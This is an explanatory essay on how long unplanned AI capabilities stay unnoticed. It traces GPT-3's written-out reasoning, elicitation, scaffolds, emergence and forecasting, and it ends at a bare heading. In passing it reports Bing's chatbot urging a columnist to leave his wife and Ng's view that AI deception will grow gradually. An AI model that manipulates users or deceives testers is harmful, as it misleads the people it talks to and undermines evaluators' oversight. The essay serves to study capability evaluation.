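# How long unplanned AI capabilities might go unnoticed after they first appear

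## When a capability appears and when someone notices it

An unplanned capability is an ability that an AI model's developers neither deliberately trained nor predicted. Users and researchers find some of these abilities within days of a model's release, and others long afterwards. The noticing delay is the time between when a model first has an ability and when somebody recognises it. This delay matters because a company decides whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, based on what it believes the model can do, and that belief is incomplete until the ability is noticed.

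### Where the abilities come from

The best-documented case involves GPT-3, a large language model that the company OpenAI presented in May 2020. Large language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer feeds the model text, much of it from the web, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

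A language model learns to translate and add because its training text contains translations and sums, and as it gets better at predicting the text, it gets better at those too. Developers don't write rules for these skills. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes training as a stage in which the model picks up a broad set of skills that it can later apply to a task. Developers often follow this stage with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples they have chosen, but most of what a model can do comes from the first stage, in which nobody selects the skills individually.

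A person uses the model by typing some text, called the prompt, which the model continues. Changing the prompt does not change the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues distinguished three ways of prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only an instruction. In one-shot prompting, it also gets one example of the task with its answer. In few-shot prompting, it gets as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100.

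OpenAI then evaluated GPT-3 by running planned tests on more than two dozen sets of problems, including translation, question answering, unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. An evaluation of this kind shows only how a model does on the tasks its designers thought to include, in the form they chose.

Release comes last, when a company may publish the model's parameters, offer the model through a website, or let other firms' software send it prompts and receive text back. GPT-3 reached the public largely through other firms' software. One of the first products to use it was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. A commenter in *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, recommended the game that August as a way to try GPT-3 for $10 a month, with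 the first week free.

By the time a model is released, its makers have a list of test scores but no list of its abilities, and they cannot read one off the parameters. Wright (2026), in *This Is the Worst Possible Time for OpenAI to…*, explains that the people who build these models still cannot look inside them completely, although a research field called interpretability has made some headway. They therefore have to find abilities by trying things out. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the ability is missing or that the prompt was wrong.

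### The right way of asking

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's performance more than people expect. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a later, further-trained version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. When they asked for the answer directly, the model got 17.7% right. When they began its reply with "Let's think step by step", it got 78.7% right. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%.

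The model and the problems were the same in all of these runs. Researchers use the term elicitation for finding the prompt, tools or extra training that brings out an ability a model already has. The results also show the difference between an ability, which is what a model can do under suitable prompting, and a tendency, which is how often it does so when people prompt it in the usual way. This version of GPT-3 had the ability to work through the problems but very little tendency to do so. An ability with such a weak tendency may well go unnoticed for a long time, because ordinary use seldom brings it out.

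"Unplanned" here excludes abilities that developers expected and set out to test, even if they didn't train for them specifically. Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to learn a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, but Brown and colleagues expected larger models to be better at it and built GPT-3 to test that expectation, so the ability doesn't count as unplanned. Solving a problem better by writing out the steps does count, because the 2020 results include no such prediction or test.

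### Four dates

How long a capability went unnoticed depends on which dates are used to mark the start and end of the interval, and there are at least four that could be used.

*Presence* is the date from which the model could use the ability if someone asked in the right way. Nobody observes it at the time, but researchers can recover it later by retrospective testing, which means testing the old model, if a copy still exists, for the newly discovered ability.

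*First display* is the date the ability first appears in the model's output, whether or not anyone recognizes it. That output may be in a log that no one reads. For most abilities, this date can no longer be determined.

*First recognition* is the date when someone first sees the output as evidence of an ability, even if that person has no standing and tells nobody.

*General recognition* is the date when the developer or the research field accepts that the ability exists. Acceptance spreads gradually, so the date is a convention, usually the publication date of a widely cited paper.

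### GPT-3 and the written-out steps

The case behind Kojima's figures has the fullest set of dates. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included another problem with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, and answered 9. Such intermediate steps became known as a chain of thought.

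The independent writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, uses a simple calculation to explain why writing out the steps helps a model solve a problem. Suppose a problem has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P. If one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. Writing out the steps replaces one hard guess with several easier ones, each with a higher P. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from 59% to 95%.

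Extra computing time alone does not explain the effect. When Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots in place of the steps, it did about as well as with no steps. Gwern speculates that the model has no working memory except the text it has already produced. He also suggests that the ability went unnoticed because people rarely show their working when they write, so a model that imitates their writing jumps to the answer.

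The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, with mixed results on arithmetic and poor results on multiplication. In July 2020, by Gwern's account, early users of OpenAI's interface and players of AI Dungeon found that the model would solve problems it normally failed if they had a fictional character work through them step by step in conversation. Some of the players posted their results on the video-game section of 4chan, an anonymous image board. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* includes archived copies of several of these posts. In one, the character is Holo, a "wise wolf"; in another, Lilly from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* does the arithmetic. The directory also includes two tweets by a user called kleptid, dated 17 July 2020.

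The trick then spread among GPT-3 enthusiasts. In 2020, someone recommended having the model add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, and a forum writer got it to total a list of numbers by making it break the job into parts and handing the parts to separate sessions. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published a version in a research paper, using the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". The same year, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In January 2022, Wei and colleagues named the method and tested it on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that one sentence could replace the worked examples.

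The evidence so far doesn't prove that the ability was in the 2020 model, because Wei and colleagues tested later versions of GPT-3 that had additional training, and Kojima and colleagues' best-known results also come from one of those versions. But Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3. On MultiArith, it scored 3.3% when asked directly and 19.0% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". It scored 8.1% with eight ordinary examples and 44.3% with eight examples that showed their working. The same sentence took the older and much smaller GPT-2 from 3.2% to 2.2%, so the ability does not seem to go back to that model. The ability was therefore present by May 2020 at the latest, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and probably slightly earlier, when training finished.

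| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (GPT-3 paper, May 2020) | First recognition (players, July 2020) | about 2 months |
| Presence (May 2020) | General recognition, if Wei and colleagues mark it (January 2022) | about 20 months |
| Presence (May 2020) | General recognition, if Kojima and colleagues mark it (May 2022) | about 24 months |
| First recognition (July 2020) | General recognition (January or May 2022) | about 18 or 22 months |

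The exact date of first display is unknown, but it fell between the end of training and July 2020. It quite possibly happened in the same game session as first recognition, in which case the two were minutes apart.

Whether the 2020 model could solve these problems is less clear than the table suggests, because it got only 44.3% of them right. Anyone who sets the bar at 80% will say that it never had the ability, and that the ability arrived with the later version, which scored 93.0% under the same prompting. On that reading, part of the wait until 2022 was not a failure to notice the ability, because it was still improving and the field took it up once it was worth using. That reading has some merit, but the rise from 8.1% to 44.3% on the same problems is large, and anyone with access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could have measured it.

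### Did the players get there first?

In April 2026 *The Atlantic* published Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Gwern also credits the gamers with finding the trick first. He writes that academic groups "rediscovered" it under new names, and that nobody had predicted it before the model's release. He has a stake in the question because he promoted the find on his own site at the time.

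The academic literature tells it differently. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, credits the method to Wei and colleagues and names the scratchpads as a forerunner. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also traces it to the research papers. The related-work section in Wei and colleagues' paper goes back to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model to explain its solutions to word problems in ordinary language. The players do not appear there. Kojima and colleagues do credit Reynolds and McDonell, while noting that the pair had treated their prompt as specific to one task and had not measured it broadly. (They measured it themselves: 72.2% on MultiArith, a little behind their own sentence.)

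Sceptics of the 4chan story add that showing your working is the first thing anyone would try on a maths problem, that people inside the laboratories had talked about it, and that nothing links the papers to a gaming board. They also have a point about the evidence, since an anonymous screenshot can be fake or show the one success in fifty attempts. Other users who tried similar things that summer got nonsense. In one case, a character wrote the answer on a blackboard, but the game never showed it.

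Most of this dispute is about influence, which does not affect the noticing delay. First recognition only requires that somebody saw the output and understood it as an ability, and the archived posts are good evidence that somebody did in July 2020. The first delay was therefore at most two months, and it was shorter if researchers at a laboratory had privately seen the ability sooner. Still, "invented AI reasoning" is too strong. Ling and colleagues had the idea of written steps three years earlier, though they trained a model to produce them. The players found that a general-purpose model could already do it. The papers then added comparisons with a baseline across many tasks and several models, which the posts lacked. Companies later trained models for the ability deliberately. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the specially trained "reasoning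 models" that were still new in 2024, and reports that one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

### Three views of the delay

People draw three different conclusions from this record. One is that capabilities can stay hidden for months or years. On this view, the figure of 20 to 24 months matters most, because developers and regulators can act only on what they have accepted as true. GPT-3's long published evaluation missed the ability because the tests required answers without intermediate steps. There is also no reason to think that a gamer would happen upon the next ability.

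Others hold that unplanned capabilities surface quickly. They point to the two months it took hobbyists, with a cheap game subscription and no access to the model's internals, to find something that was not in its makers' paper. They argue that if enough curious people use a model, somebody will find whatever it can do. In their view, the remaining year and a half was spent publicizing the finding and measuring it properly.

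The third view is that the delay depends mainly on the observers. Game players and professional researchers both had access to the same model in 2020, but the two groups discovered the same fact roughly 18 months apart. If that is typical, nobody can say how long an ability stays hidden without knowing who is looking, what they expect to see, and whether anyone with authority would believe them.

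## The case that a capability can stay hidden for months or years

People who expect long delays usually argue from how little developers know about a model when they release it. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) wrote that there is "no known evaluation or analysis procedure that can rule out surprises" like the written-out reasoning that users found in GPT-3. Bowman, who worked at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, compared paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because the buyer can be confident that it will be better overall but can say little about which new skills it will have. He made the remark about surprises in a part of the paper that he described as more speculative than the rest, but it is hard to find anyone who claims to have such a procedure.

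*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why developers can forecast a model's overall performance more reliably than its individual skills. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together, its average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which they can extend to forecast the next model's error. Accuracy on a single skill can rise much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

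Researchers dispute how abrupt such jumps are, but the case for long delays rests more on another of the paper's points. A language model accepts any text as input, so a whole area of competence may stay unknown until somebody enters a prompt that requires it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. They gave models short descriptions drawn from the records of defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm that produces risk scores for this purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

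The model reached a modest 63% accuracy without clever prompting. The example is more worrying in one way because the ability and its bias were both easy to find, yet would have stayed unknown if nobody had thought to check.

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, said at a conference in February 2023 that you have to "deploy it to a million people" before you discover some of what a model can do (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, The Washington Post). He said that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found it could speak Italian and write Python code, which nobody had anticipated. The company learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. He worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

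That same week, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", according to Fortune (2023).

Both men worked for companies that wanted to release models, and the idea that only release can reveal what a model does is convenient for such companies. Scott was also describing a tendency, not a capability, since nobody doubted that a chatbot could write a love letter. Amodei's example is better evidence because it shows that a model's maker can miss an ability that a user finds, although it doesn't show that the ability stayed hidden for long.

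### What a failed prompt proves

The reasoning behind this view predates these remarks. In July 2020 Arram Sabeti, an early user of GPT-3, wrote in *GPT-3*, a post on his blog arr.am, that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Gwern, another early user, likewise argued that testers should ask whether any prompt works, and that trying one prompt does little to answer that question.

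A claim that a model can't do something covers every possible prompt. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than any team could try. In an example from CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, a model never lies in a hundred tests, but the tester learns only how it behaves in those hundred situations.

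The prompt that reveals a capability may also be unusual. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes a demonstration by the philosopher Raphaël Millière in March 2023. When he asked a GPT model for the 83rd Fibonacci number, it got the answer wrong. He also typed in a program that calculates the number, which few people testing a model's arithmetic would have thought to do. The model worked through the program and got the answer right, even though it had no tool for running code.

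The asymmetry between successes and failures is weaker in practice than it is in logic. Bowman warns that one success is weak evidence of a general ability, because the model may have memorized that example, or the person showing it may have picked it from many failures. And if many skilled people try many different prompts for a year and none works, the ability is probably missing, or at least very hard to reach. Bowman thought the models of his day had real weaknesses, for instance in handling negation.

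A claim that a model lacks a capability is weakest when it rests on one team's prompts over a few weeks, which is often all a developer has at release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider with more computing power, better software or different ideas about what to try may get the model to do more.

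This argument shows that long delays are possible, but not how long an ability will stay hidden. It applies equally to a model released yesterday and to one released five years ago, and no number of failed tests could refute it. To show that abilities do stay hidden, someone has to find one in a model while ordinary prompts fail to bring it out.

### An ability caught before it showed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but never showed it a small blue one. They saved copies of the model during training and tested whether each copy could produce small blue circles.

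They tried the ordinary request first. In some of their five training runs, the model produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, but in the others it never learned to. They then tried overprompting, which meant asking for a more intense blue than they wanted, and direct intervention, which meant altering the numbers inside the model that represent the colour. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and no method worked before then.

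For about 2,000 training steps, the model could draw small blue circles but didn't do so when asked. Park and colleagues found out why by putting the part of the finished model that processes the request into earlier copies. The ordinary request then worked on copies from about the point where the other two methods had started to work. In the last stretch of training, the model had mainly been learning to connect the request to something it could already do.

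The result was starker with photographs of celebrities. Ordinary requests for a woman wearing a hat failed throughout 2 million training steps, while direct intervention began to succeed at around 500,000 steps. Anyone testing the model only with ordinary requests would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

The work by Park and colleagues is the cleanest evidence that an ability can exist before it shows, but they acknowledge that most of their findings rest on artificial data with very simple concepts. They also measured the delay in training steps, which can't be converted into months of public use. And they knew exactly which ability to look for, which nobody does when a capability is unplanned.

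### More from the same parameters

For language models, the closest equivalent is to keep a model's parameters fixed and see how much its results can improve. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing only how they sampled answers from the model.

A language model normally writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. To favour answers with a high overall probability, Karan and Du raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers. Suppose that starting with word A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, while starting with word B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling starts with B 60% of the time. When the probabilities are raised to the fourth power, A's answer has a weight of 0.0256 and B's three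 answers have a combined weight of 0.0048, so the method starts with A 84% of the time.

Nobody can compute this for every possible answer, so the program approximates it. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this as the answer grows. The method uses no answer key and no training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

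Karan and Du compared their method with reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding correct answers, on three small models. The table shows the share of problems that two of the models solved in MATH500 (competition maths) and HumanEval (programming). The reinforcement learning used only maths problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning |
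|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

In the first row, the method recovers most of what the extra training achieved, from a model that Alibaba had released about a year earlier. But most of that gain was available from the day of release, so it had not lain hidden for a year. The low-temperature column shows that about 19 of the 25 points gained in that row come from a standard setting anyone could have used, which makes the model favour the most likely token at each step. The new method adds to this, especially in Phi's programming, but much less than a comparison with ordinary sampling suggests.

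Work from 2026 finds large performance gains from changing the software around a model. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model instructions and tools, tracks its work and checks its results. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had three models improve their own scaffolds. Each model studied its failed attempts and proposed small changes, and the system kept a change only if it raised a score without lowering another. Scores rose for all nine combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on AppWorld, a test of completing tasks across apps, where GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%.

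The changes were mostly mundane, such as creating the required output file early or not repeating a command that had just failed. Zhang and colleagues began with a deliberately minimal scaffold, which left a lot of room to improve. They also used the held-out tasks to decide which changes to keep, so the scores on those tasks are somewhat inflated.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison of three scaffolds, using five recent models and a set of general-assistant tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. One scaffold also had different tools, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results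 did not support this, so we can't assume that capabilities will be noticed sooner in stronger models.

### Was the ability there all along?

One can accept all these results and still say that the original model lacked the ability, because every method adds more computing, better instructions or extra software. If enough is added, almost any ability will count as present. For example, answers to the AIME, a maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 tries, even though it can't do the maths.

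People who test models face this problem now. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new model, describes models that solve hard problems only on occasional attempts. Its solution is to sample many times and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is useful for research but little help to a user who can't tell which attempt is right.

Some researchers define capabilities more strictly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum chance of success, to separate reliable ability from "lucky guesses". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance stays well above a baseline across many prompts and survives small changes in wording. By that standard, GPT-3 may well have lacked written-out reasoning in 2020, since most prompts failed to produce it. However, the same paper distinguishes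 "latent" capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

When a scaffold improves a model's performance, it can be unclear whether the ability belongs to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 to 0.22 in accuracy from a scaffold it built for itself, and more from scaffolds that stronger models built. Some of that extra gain may reflect the stronger models' abilities. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) advises testing a model with several scaffolds and not crediting it with an advantage that appears with only one.

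The other answer is that the ability was there, because the parameters never changed. Anyone who had a copy of the model and knew the method could have used it on the first day. Nor can elicitation produce any result one likes. In the experiment with the circles, every method failed before about 6,000 steps. *SIA* (2026) reports a similar limit in a language model. Changing only the scaffold raised its score on LawBench, a legal test, from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training it as well brought the score to 70.1%. On a task that involved making a piece of code run faster, scaffold changes moved the score only from 0.105 to 0.120, while adding training took it to 1.475. (Of course, a better scaffold might still turn up, since a failed scaffold proves no more than a failed prompt.)

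The second answer is better for measuring how long an ability goes unnoticed, within limits. We can reasonably call an ability present if the method that brings it out doesn't supply the answers, works on new problems and takes far less compute than training. The prompt "Let's think step by step" easily meets these conditions. Karan and Du's method also meets them, although it uses nine times the usual number of tokens. Making a thousand random guesses doesn't meet them. A scaffold designed by a stronger model is a borderline case.

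The stricter definitions, which count an ability as present only once somebody knows how to bring it out, are useful for saying how good a model was on a given day. But they rule out long delays by definition without reducing the risk to a developer. A company that publishes its model's parameters can't take them back when somebody finds a better prompt two years later.

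## The case that unplanned capabilities come to light quickly

People who expect short delays often point to the number of users, but they also make three arguments that would hold with far fewer users. The first is that abilities grow gradually, so a weak form gives warning of a strong one. The second is that a model's performance on different tasks rises and falls together, so its general level shows roughly what it can do. The third is that the first version of anything is usually poor, so missing it for a while does little harm.

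### Sudden jumps or harsh marking

Some graphs of model performance pose a problem for the first argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used "emergent" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On their graphs, performance stays near random guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply beyond a certain size. For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists many more cases.

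An emergent ability need not be unplanned, since examiners had written the MMLU questions in advance. But if such jumps are real, a developer can test a small model, find nothing, and learn little about the next one. This happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building one that reads text in both directions. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3.

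Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of digits right | Whole answer right |
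|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 98% | 9.8 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, the model goes from 8 correct digits to 9.8, but its exam mark goes from 11% to 82%. Nothing sudden has happened to the model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' version of the calculation, the average error per token falls smoothly as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−error), and the chance of getting ten right is e^(−10 × error). Halving the error from about 0.22 to 0.11 takes the model from the second row to the third and triples its mark. (Digits aren't really independent, as the paper concedes, but the curves have the right shape.)

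Small tests make the jump look sharper still. A model that gets each digit right half the time will produce a perfect ten-digit answer about once in a thousand tries. About nine times out of ten, it will score zero on a 100-question test and appear unable to add.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump in performance became a smooth improvement. With all-or-nothing marking but many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, they found that two metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the correct text, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. They also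 deliberately produced a jump by counting a network's reconstruction of an image as a success only when its error fell below a cutoff.

In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2024) expects AI's ability to deceive to grow gradually, as a child's does, so that people who keep testing will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance". He gives the example of a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter sent her little brother to mislead Ng about where she was hiding, but gave the instructions in a stage whisper that Ng could hear.

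### Who is watching the gradual part?

Ng's conclusion holds only if someone is measuring the right thing. A researcher can count correct digits only after thinking to test addition. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves for tasks that other people had already chosen, and no one can draw such a curve for an ability that nobody has thought of.

The strongest argument that unplanned capabilities come to light quickly is that a half-formed ability will show up in ordinary use. At 80% accuracy per digit, one answer in nine is completely right, so users who happen to ask will see the ability without planning a test. Ordinary use works well for revealing abilities people already call on, such as doing sums, but less well for GPT-3's written-out reasoning, which the usual prompts rarely brought out.

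All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. If a harmful task takes ten steps and does harm only if all ten succeed, one new model could raise the chance of harm from 11% to 82%. A tester who scores each step separately would see the increase coming, if they know which steps to score.

Scoring that gives partial credit doesn't remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes rescoring MMLU and another exam, C-Eval, by how much probability the model gave to each option. Performance still began to rise only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. Wei and colleagues had found that a finer measure improved in small models whose exam scores were flat, but said this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that emergent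 abilities are impossible.

### The same model, trained again

Most of these graphs show one model at each size. A model begins training with random numbers as its parameters, and different starting numbers produce a different finished model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues reported how much the starting numbers matter. They used Pythia, a family of small public models with saved copies from throughout training. They studied five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size with different starting numbers.

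In one very simple test, the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then again from 1 to 8, and the model had to supply the final 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this. Some of the smaller models never did, although they differed from successful ones only in their starting numbers. The models that learned it did so at different points in training, and the larger ones learned it earlier on average.

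The change was also abrupt. The probability a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. That probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring can't explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps in performance to the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the model just after a jump and put them into the copy from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which indicates that the earlier copy had done worse largely because it was drawing on the wrong tokens.

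In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in its training data and one that mostly couldn't. The share of models that succeeded rose smoothly with size, even though a graph showing only one model at each size could show a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

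In this result, the first successes appear at sizes well below the one where most models succeed, so there is an early warning. But a developer has to train several models to be likely to see it. If 20% of small models gain an ability, a developer who trains one has an 80% chance of missing it, while one who trains ten has an 11% chance. Few companies would pay to train a large model ten times.

Baherwani and colleagues point out that the evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from elementary skills. Much larger models learn those skills reliably. It is still unknown whether luck plays as large a part in whether a large model learns the skills it is barely capable of learning.

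### One general level

The second argument relies on knowing how good a model is overall. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They then looked for the weighted sums of these scores that best captured the differences between models. One sum, in effect a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three sums together captured about 97%.

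They used those three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to forecast a model's error rate E on some other task, with the formula

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where the βs and α are constants that they estimated from weaker models. This gives an S-shaped curve, which can look like a jump if the graph has only a few models on it.

Ruan and colleagues made good forecasts of how stronger models would do on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They based these forecasts on weaker models, some of which scored barely above chance. They also closely predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step work with tools, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and by September it had checked them against 20 newer models and found that the forecasts for the emergent tasks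 held up.

More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Squaring 0.73 gives about 0.53, so a model's rank on one test typically accounts for only about half of the variation in its rank on another.

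Even that may make the argument look stronger than it is. Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. It is harder to tell whether this month's model has a skill that last month's lacked, which is the kind of thing a developer wants to know.

The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because companies work on all of them at once to please their customers.

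The second argument holds only in the deep world. In the contingent world, a high general score reflects how many things a company has worked on, so it isn't evidence of unplanned capabilities, which by definition the company hasn't worked on. GPT-3 seemed to fit the deep world, because its developers trained it only to predict text and it also learned to translate and add. Epoch AI sees weak evidence for the contingent world in newer models. After general ability, the next pattern in its data was a tendency to do well at computer tasks and badly at vision and advanced maths, which a colleague recognised as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. That would be much more informative than another coding test.

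Even in the deep world, nobody can tell from a general score what to try. Ruan and colleagues could forecast from weaker models how much a chain of thought would help stronger ones, but only because other people had already discovered the method. In the spring of 2020, before that discovery, nobody could have put it in the table. A developer can sensibly treat a rise in the general score as a reason to repeat old tests that earlier models failed.

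### What can still be forecast

Developers can forecast a model's average error in predicting text very well, but its score on a particular task is harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines 46 tasks from earlier work and finds smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, larger models did worse, or the scores went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to use or improved suddenly. Schaeffer argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in scores were largely due to how answers were marked, then co-authored *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

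*Small-Scale Experiments*, an overview from August 2026, reports that well-chosen metrics remove some of this irregularity but not all of it. It also reports that a model's average error in predicting text corresponds closely to its abilities, even across different designs, as long as the training data stays the same. Companies most want to compare each new model with the previous one, but the result is least useful there because they change the training data between models.

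Performance on tasks that somebody has named is still fairly predictable. A forecaster can often use scores from many models to predict how well the next one will do, and use many small training runs to estimate how likely a model of a given size is to gain a skill. Neither method shows which unnamed tasks to worry about.

### Poor first versions

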